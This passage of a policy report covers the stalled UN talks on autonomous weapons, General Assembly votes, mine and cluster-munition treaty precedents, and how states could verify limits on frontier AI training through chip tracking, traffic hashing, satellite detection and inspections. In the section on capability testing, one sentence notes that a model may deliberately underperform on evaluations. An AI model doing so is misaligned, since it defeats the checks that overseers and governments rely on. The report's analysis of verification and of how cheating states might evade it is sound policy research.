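| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", its legal force undecided |
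| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia never accepted the word "negotiate" during the talks. Løvold writes that the head of its delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was stalling in bad faith and that the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept.

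The United States objected to binding rules and largely wants each country to control its own weapons under the existing laws of war. During the same week, President Trump's officials reported an oral understanding with China on human control of military AI, so Washington was willing to accept the principle privately but not as law. Israel also opposed binding rules. All three countries are developing these weapons, and Russia is fighting a war in which both sides are making their drones more autonomous.

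The positions of other military powers were less clear. France and Germany were in the group of 50 that called for a strict negotiating timetable in October, but the Guardian lists them, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement in November. France may have held both positions, since it was promoting a mix of binding and non-binding rules. China said it was open to a new protocol, but its support may be limited, because in 2018 it proposed a definition of autonomous weapons so narrow that it covered only those nobody could switch off once they had started.

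The expert group now has two years to write the instrument. The conference's Swiss president, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*, said the members would decide at the end whether it would be binding, non-binding or a mixture. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the work would involve intensive negotiation however the mandate described it. She is probably right that losing one verb matters little, but losing the reference to prohibitions matters more, because Russia or the United States can argue in 2028 that nobody agreed to write any.

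In July 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes this as a deadline for starting negotiations. Nakamitsu, quoted in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), said Guterres wanted the treaty finished by then, which matches his original request. States missed the deadline under either description, and Guterres will have left office about two years before the expert group's mandate ends.

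### The votes in the General Assembly

While the Geneva talks stalled, Austria and other supporters of a treaty took the subject to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. It has since added resolutions on military AI in general and on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions. The first three columns of results are from the full Assembly, and the last is from its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state.

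| Resolution | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Committee, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 152–4–11 | 166–3–15 | 164–6–7 | 163 for, 5 against |
| Military AI | None | 159–2–5 | 167 for, 5 against | No count reported |
| AI in nuclear command | None | None | 118–9–44 | No count reported |

*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* gives the totals in favour of the autonomous weapons text for 2023 and 2024, and the UN General Assembly's official record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), gives the 2025 result. Russia voted against the text every year. The United States voted for it in 2023 and 2024, then against it in 2025, after Trump returned to office. It made the same switch on the military AI text, which Russia had opposed from the start. In the October 2026 committee vote, both countries again opposed the autonomous weapons text,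 as did Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). The full Assembly usually confirms the committee's texts in December.

The number of states voting for the resolutions on autonomous weapons has hardly changed, even though each resolution asked for more than the last. In the committee, 164 states voted for the resolution in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The second set up talks in New York that every state could attend, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports. The third called on the Geneva group to finish its text with a view to future negotiations, and the fourth called for the negotiations themselves. It is harder to keep governments'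 support for treaty negotiations than for a survey of their views, so the steady vote is evidence of some progress.

The text on military AI has led to less. Its sponsors introduced it in 2025 with 63 states as co-sponsors and proposed three days of informal talks in Geneva the following year, according to a United Nations transcript. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the United States has since said the UN is the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain".

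The vote on the nuclear resolution shows that a government can reject a text whose main idea it accepts. The resolution calls for "human control and oversight" of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until those weapons are eliminated. The United Nations recorded votes against it from Britain, France, Russia and the United States. Yet Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the United States repeated this with China in 2024. One difference is that the resolution covers more than the decision to launch. Command and communications systems include warning sensors and data links that armed forces may want to automate. The nuclear-armed states may also dislike letting a majority without such weapons write rules for them.

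India told the First Committee in October 2026 that humans should decide on any use of nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). In early December, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also asked for human control of these weapons, but the nuclear powers did not attend their meeting (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026).

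### Voluntary promises

Some governments tried to avoid the treaty dispute by making voluntary promises about military AI. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, in February 2023, and about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. Only 35 endorsed the principles at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

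The United States launched its own political declaration at the first summit. It asks states to keep military AI within the law, test it properly, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. These promises were supposed to be easier to agree on than a treaty because they are not legally binding. The fall from 61 to 35 suggests that states are reluctant to join even without a legal obligation.

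### The treaties on mines and cluster munitions

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate outside the Convention, as governments did over landmines. When the Convention's members failed to agree on a ban in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write their own. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt it. The United States asked for an exception for the mines defending South Korea and withdrew from the talks when it could not get one. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, fourteen months after Canada's invitation.

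Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the Convention's members refused in 2006 to negotiate a ban. Governments adopted a treaty banning them in Dublin in May 2008. Three years later the United States, supported by Russia, China and India, proposed a weaker protocol within the Convention. About 50 states blocked it because it would have permitted weapons that their own treaty banned. The consensus requirement can therefore also protect small states from a bad rule.

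The United States, Russia, China and India never joined either treaty, but there is some evidence that the treaties changed non-members' behavior. The United States stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them, citing falling orders and the political climate. By then, many investors had excluded companies that made such weapons.

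It is hard to tell how much of this the treaties caused. The United States had already banned exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the Ottawa treaty, and its army was not fighting a war in which it wanted many mines. The norm influenced non-members while they had little use for the weapons, but their restraint weakened when the war in Ukraine made the weapons useful. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, and both sides have used cluster munitions. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, and Lithuania has also left the treaty on cluster munitions.

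A breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons would start from a weaker position than the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions did. The drawbacks of replacing mines with other weapons were tolerable for armies in the 1990s, but many armies now see autonomous drones as the future of war. Britain, France and Germany joined both earlier treaties but seem reluctant to join this one. Negotiations could still be quick. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions ban, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

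### What twelve years of talks achieved

The Geneva talks support the pessimists' view that a large forum cannot bind a major power against its will. The consensus rule is only part of the reason the talks have not produced a treaty. A majority of states could have written one elsewhere at any time since 2014. They stayed because a treaty without the United States and Russia would not cover much of the problem, and they kept making concessions in the hope of bringing both in. Majority voting would probably have produced a treaty years ago, but Russia would not have joined it.

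The talks have produced shared language and large majorities, as optimists point out, but governments can still go back on both the wording and their votes. Diplomats who could not agree in 2014 on what an autonomous weapon was now have a draft that distinguishes weapons to ban from weapons to restrict, and a future conference could start from it. Yet in September the United States and Russia removed the human check from the text, even though "human control" had for years been one of the most repeated phrases in the debate. The United States also reversed its vote in the Assembly after one election.

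Pessimists are probably right that the talks won't bind the major powers, but the talks can still, as optimists argue, prepare a text for when one of those powers changes its mind. Waiting makes agreement harder because armies keep buying the weapons, and governments find it easier to give up a weapon they have never relied on, as they did with blinding lasers. Brazil's delegate told the November conference that armed forces already use autonomous weapons.

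### How far this applies to frontier AI

The parallel with frontier AI is imperfect because private companies build it. A limit on autonomous weapons restricts a government's own army, possibly during a war. A rule on how companies test their models restricts governments less, and they already regulate companies that make aircraft and medicines. Russia also has less to lose from rules on frontier AI, since it has no leading developer. But the American government now treats its AI companies as a source of national power, so the United States, which has the most to lose, would have the role in talks on frontier AI that Russia had in Geneva.

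Negotiators on frontier AI would also have less to build on. Those in Geneva could start from the laws of war, which every government accepts, and restate those laws when they ran into trouble, but talks on frontier AI would have no such fallback. Definitions would also become outdated faster. The basic description of an autonomous weapon still works after a decade, but a limit based on the capabilities of today's models might be useless before the negotiations ended.

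Foreign customers could still push American companies to accept testing or reporting rules. Textron is only a modest precedent for stricter rules, because cluster bombs were a small part of its business, while frontier models are the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The treaties on mines and cluster munitions also reduced harm gradually, since each army that stopped laying mines spared some civilians, whatever other armies did. Rules on reporting AI incidents or preventing misuse could work the same way. Loss of control is different, because a single developer outside the treaty could cause a disaster that spread to every member.

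If governments open talks on frontier AI, they should settle the voting rule first. A conference that can adopt a text by a two-thirds majority, as in Oslo in 1997, would let the United States and China bargain over the contents without letting either block the text. They could still refuse to join, but other governments would learn this within a year or two, early enough to plan for it.

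## Whether commitments on AI could be checked and kept up to date

A government that accepts a limit on frontier AI will want to know whether its rivals are complying and whether the limit still makes sense a few years later. Jeremie Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI has advised the US government on AI risk, expects that only a deadly accident would push Washington and Beijing into a deal. Even then, he told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, the United States would lack the technology to confirm that China had stopped. His pessimism about verification is justified for only some commitments.

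### What a state would have to check

Under the main proposals, governments would limit or register large training runs, and developers would test models for dangerous capabilities and report incidents. These commitments would leave different kinds of evidence.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of training runs into two tasks. The checking state must confirm that the other side's declared uses of AI chips are what it claims, and that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared run could take place in a secret data centre or inside a known one. Satellites might find a secret data centre but cannot show what a known one is computing, so the checking state needs more than one method.

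The study describes six:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each might eventually provide enough evidence alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

A register of chips would support the other checks, and it is practical because so few companies make the essential parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory those processors need. Inspectors at a few factories could count new chips and follow them to data centres. Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2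 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Outside evaluators test for dangerous capabilities by trying to make a model do something harmful, such as plan a cyberattack. They need access to the model, which developers do not always give, and proof that the model they tested is the one the company uses. A failed attempt does not prove that the capability is absent, because the testers may have missed it or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Evaluators also cannot settle the question by examining the model's internal workings, because the techniques for doing so are still inadequate, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Users can remove the safeguards from open models, as the Paris signatories acknowledged in the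 text published by the Dutch government, so a test of the published version may miss what a modified copy will do.

Most evidence of an incident is in the developer's own records, though a victim may have some too. Inspectors could compare a developer's incident reports with its internal alerts, but only if the rules required developers to keep their logs.

Vague wording can make a commitment impossible to check, whatever the technology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it doesn't name the auditors or settle what they must test. The signatories also say only that they "believe" they "should" adopt these controls, so nobody could show that they had broken their promise. A writer who had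 negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government objected to this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

### What exists now and what needs years of work

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compared what states could verify immediately with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. States could already check an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues expect that states could do so within five years. They expect only limited verification of AI in weapons even then.

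*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one way to check a data centre's activity without copying its secrets. A device on the cable between the data centre and the outside world computes a short code, called a hash, from all the traffic and records the time. The hash does not reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different hash. The developer declares what it ran. If inspectors later ask about a particular day, the developer must show that the declared work matches the recorded hashes. A mismatch would suggest that the centre had run something else. The method cannot detect a data centre that nobody has declared.

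Harack and colleagues would add a data centre, inspected and trusted by both sides, for running confidential checks. No such system is in general use, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the chip and network methods until research advances. The experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagreed widely about building checks into hardware. The most optimistic estimate was two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic was "total impossibility". Governments should not rely on such hardware in a treaty yet, but if the optimistic cost estimate is right, they could afford a pilot to test whether it works.

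Human inspectors could start sooner. The commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read messages, code and records of chip use without being able to change them, question staff and visit data centres. This would need little new technology because most AI companies already keep detailed internal logs. Inspectors would probably catch a large forbidden training run at a declared laboratory, because it would involve so many employees and records.

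The more automated methods would still be worth having because they would make a limit less costly. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. He says he is not an expert, but the reasoning is sound: if inspectors could tell permitted work from forbidden training, the data centres could keep serving customers.

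### Whether a country could hide a large training run

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10^27 operations, the limit in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, and a government secretly attempts one over 100 days. Its chips each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100.

- 100 days × 86,400 seconds a day = 8.64 million seconds
- 10^27 ÷ 8.64 million = about 1.16 × 10^20 operations a second
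- 1.16 × 10^20 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = about 290,000 chips

An H100 uses 700 watts, so 290,000 of them would need about 200 megawatts, plus power for the equipment around them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which gives roughly 375 megawatts for 290,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, compares such a site to a small city and notes that even public satellite images show the transmission lines it would need.

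A government could try to generate the power on site. Scher and Thiergart think it may be possible to do this covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. But the site would still need cooling equipment, which is the main thing that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

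A single site with 290,000 chips would be very hard to hide today. A government could split a forbidden training run among about thirty sites of 10,000 chips each, near the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that training across many sites will lose little efficiency. But the sites would need untraced chips, and more people would know the secret. Doing the run inside a large declared data centre would be much easier, so checks at known sites are the most urgent need.

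Hiding a training run gets easier as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, or falling nearly threefold a year. If it falls exactly threefold, a model that takes 290,000 chips to train today would take about 97,000 a year later. The table continues this calculation, assuming the same type of chip and 100 days of training.

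| Years later | Chips | Power | Chance of finding a single site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290,000 | 375 MW | Very good |
| 1 | 97,000 | 125 MW | Good, though a determined state might hide it |
| 2 | 32,000 | 42 MW | Fair if the state disguises the site |
| 3 | 11,000 | 14 MW | Near the limit for satellites |
| 4 | 3,600 | 5 MW | Poor, since its cooling may resemble a hospital's |

The Epoch estimate is uncertain, ranging from a halving every five months to one every fourteen months, or roughly a fivefold to a twofold gain each year. Faster chips would also reduce the number needed, and a government willing to train for 300 days could cut it by a further two-thirds.

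After one year the run would also be legal, because it would use only about 3.3 × 10^26 operations. To keep covering the same capability, the parties would have to lower the limit by two-thirds every year, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of verification to fail. Controlling new chips at the factory would be more reliable, and if it worked, inspectors would only have to find the hidden chips that existed when the agreement began.

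### Nuclear material and biological weapons

Inspectors could count chips much as they count nuclear material, and check whether any had been diverted to a forbidden training run. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the nuclear inspectors' methods one by one for lessons on AI. But nuclear material differs from AI in two ways. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses a figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Stolen uranium also leaves a gap in the owner's stock, whereas a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

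Misuse of AI is closer to biology, where a small laboratory can do great harm and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin.

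Governments later tried to add a way of checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Arms Control Association recounts that an expert study found useful measures were available, and in 1995 members began to negotiate a binding protocol. The chair's 2001 draft would have required states to declare relevant sites, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating governments had supported the draft as a basis for a decision by the time the American delegate, Donald Mahley, spoke on 25 July.

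Mahley rejected the biological weapons protocol, saying it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The Acronym Institute reports that the United States would not accept the text "even with changes". The talks then collapsed, according to Whitehair and Brugger. Some observers thought the talks would have failed anyway, because other governments were trying to weaken the convention. The convention now has 189 parties and still no independent inspectors (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026).

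Mahley's complaints that the inspections were too weak and too intrusive are compatible, because a short visit to a vaccine plant can reveal a company's methods and still miss a weapons programme. Supporters of the protocol could fairly answer that even imperfect visits would have made cheating harder. AI inspections are likely to raise the same dispute, and the United States again has the leading industry and the most secrets to lose.

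### Whether inspectors would learn too much

In 1963, a ban on underground nuclear tests was hard to verify because instruments could not always tell a test from an earthquake. A complete test ban therefore needed on-site inspections. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

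Daley argues that AI will worsen the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets. Better analysis of monitoring data detects more violations, but it also reveals more about a rival's work. If a government shares less data to protect its secrets, doubts remain, and opponents at home can use them to demand more inspection. He suggests a smaller bargain in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance without agreeing to limit them. Even this would appeal to the country in the lead only if it did not expect its lead to last.

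Engineers have several partial remedies. In confidential computing, both sides agree on a program, run it on data that neither shows the other, and see only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this would probably not withstand every attack by a state. Tamper-detecting power meters reveal less, because they measure how much electricity the chips use, not what they compute. Governments might accept them even at military data centres where they would never admit a foreign inspector.

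AI Frontiers argues that human inspection would expose few additional company secrets because states can already steal so many. It notes that Russian and American inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades to count warheads. But inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build them, while a laboratory's code and work logs could teach a rival a great deal. Easy theft is a reason to improve security, and a government already worried about Chinese espionage is unlikely to give Chinese inspectors access to such records. Full access is realistic only if both governments fear an uncontrolled AI system more than they fear each other.

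For now, this leaves a fairly short list of commitments that states could check.

| Commitment | Could states check it today? | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Build no very large secret data centre | Mostly, by satellite and power data | Smaller or well-disguised sites |
| Declare large training runs in advance | Partly, if cloud companies refuse undeclared customers | Runs on chips that a developer or government owns |
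| Let outsiders test a model before release | Yes, if they have enough access | Untested skills, and models kept for internal use |
| Report incidents that affect outsiders | Partly, through victims and whistleblowers | Intrusions that nobody notices |
| Keep training at known sites below a limit | Only with very intrusive inspection | Work that staff and officials conspire to hide |
| Never use AI to make biological weapons | No | Most small-scale misuse |

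The second commitment relies on cloud companies. Under a scheme that the Scientific Advisory Board considers technically feasible, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The cloud company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before giving the developer access.

A ban can be useful even if states cannot check compliance with it. Resolution 1540 has no reliable way to find a hidden laboratory, but it gives police and prosecutors a law to use when they discover one. Limits on the leading powers would need stronger checks, since neither would hold back based only on the other's promise.

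### Whether treaties are too slow

Critics of treaties also argue that AI would change before any agreement took effect. The record gives them plenty of support.

| Agreement | Starting point | Took effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland's first UN proposal, October 1958 | March 1970 | 11 years 5 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | American draft treaty, April 1984 | April 1997 | 13 years |
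| Scientific Panel on AI | World leaders' promise, September 2024 | Members took office, February 2026 | 17 months |

Negotiations can be slow even when the subject is urgent. The World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens for later. In July 2026 Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that countries had failed to settle the annex at a seventh meeting, and that they could not consider signing the agreement until they did.

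AI moves much faster. One measure is the length of the tasks that a leading model completes about half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR's January 2026 figures showed this length doubling about every three months since 2024, though later readings by others suggest four months. At the slower rate, it would grow about nineteenfold in the 17 months it took to set up the Scientific Panel. If efficiency tripled each year, the number of chips needed for a given model would fall nearly fivefold over the same period. Nobody can sensibly project either trend over 13 years, but a technical limit fixed at the start of talks that long would be worthless by the end.

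Disagreement between governments caused much of the delay in these examples. Once the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it took only two and a half years to take effect. After years of failed talks, negotiators finished the partial test ban in less than two weeks in July 1963, and it was in force by October. They finished quickly largely because they left out the tests whose ban would have required inspections to verify. The United States and China might also quickly agree to declare training runs and leave out anything that requires inspectors inside a laboratory.

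Domestic approval can add further delay. Harris thinks a treaty is unrealistic because a two-thirds majority of the US Senate would have to approve it. A president could make a political agreement with China without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it just as easily.

The argument about speed is also much stronger against numerical limits than against duties. A limit of 10^27 operations soon becomes outdated, but a duty to warn another country within 72 hours that an agent has entered its systems remains relevant however capable the agent is.

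### Rules that can change without a new treaty

Governments have found ways to keep commitments up to date in other treaties. The Montreal Protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. It also required members to have experts review the science at least every four years, and it let members tighten these limits without a new round of ratification. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice.

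The members first used this procedure in 1990, when they agreed to end most use of these chemicals in developed countries by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

An AI treaty could copy this division. The main text would contain the lasting duties, and members could adjust the computing limit by vote. A review every four years would be far too slow, since a threefold yearly gain would by then have cut the computing needed by a factor of 81. The limit could instead fall by two-thirds each year unless members voted to change the rate. If they failed to agree, the stricter limit would take effect by default, much as sanctions would return by default under the Iran agreement's snapback. The United States and China would probably each insist on the right to block a change, but blocking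 one would leave the automatic reduction in place.

Technical annexes are another option. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists controlled chemicals in an annex that members can change by a simpler procedure than a full amendment. After a Novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members agreed in November 2019 to add that group of chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. An AI annex would need shorter deadlines and a way to make temporary changes in an emergency.

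Governments could also delegate the details to specialists. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would set a computing threshold, above which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company management. The institutes could revise their tests whenever new models appeared. But the existing network does not include China, which would be unlikely to accept tests it had not helped write. Parliaments might also object if officials could decide which models were legal. The treaty could address this objection by having governments decide which dangers to prohibit and letting the institutes choose how to test for them.

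None of these procedures solves the detection problem. Each time members lowered the limit to match better training methods, inspectors would have to find and check more sites, including smaller ones. A treaty that updated its limit every year would therefore also need to control new chips from the start, before a forbidden training run could fit in an ordinary-looking building.
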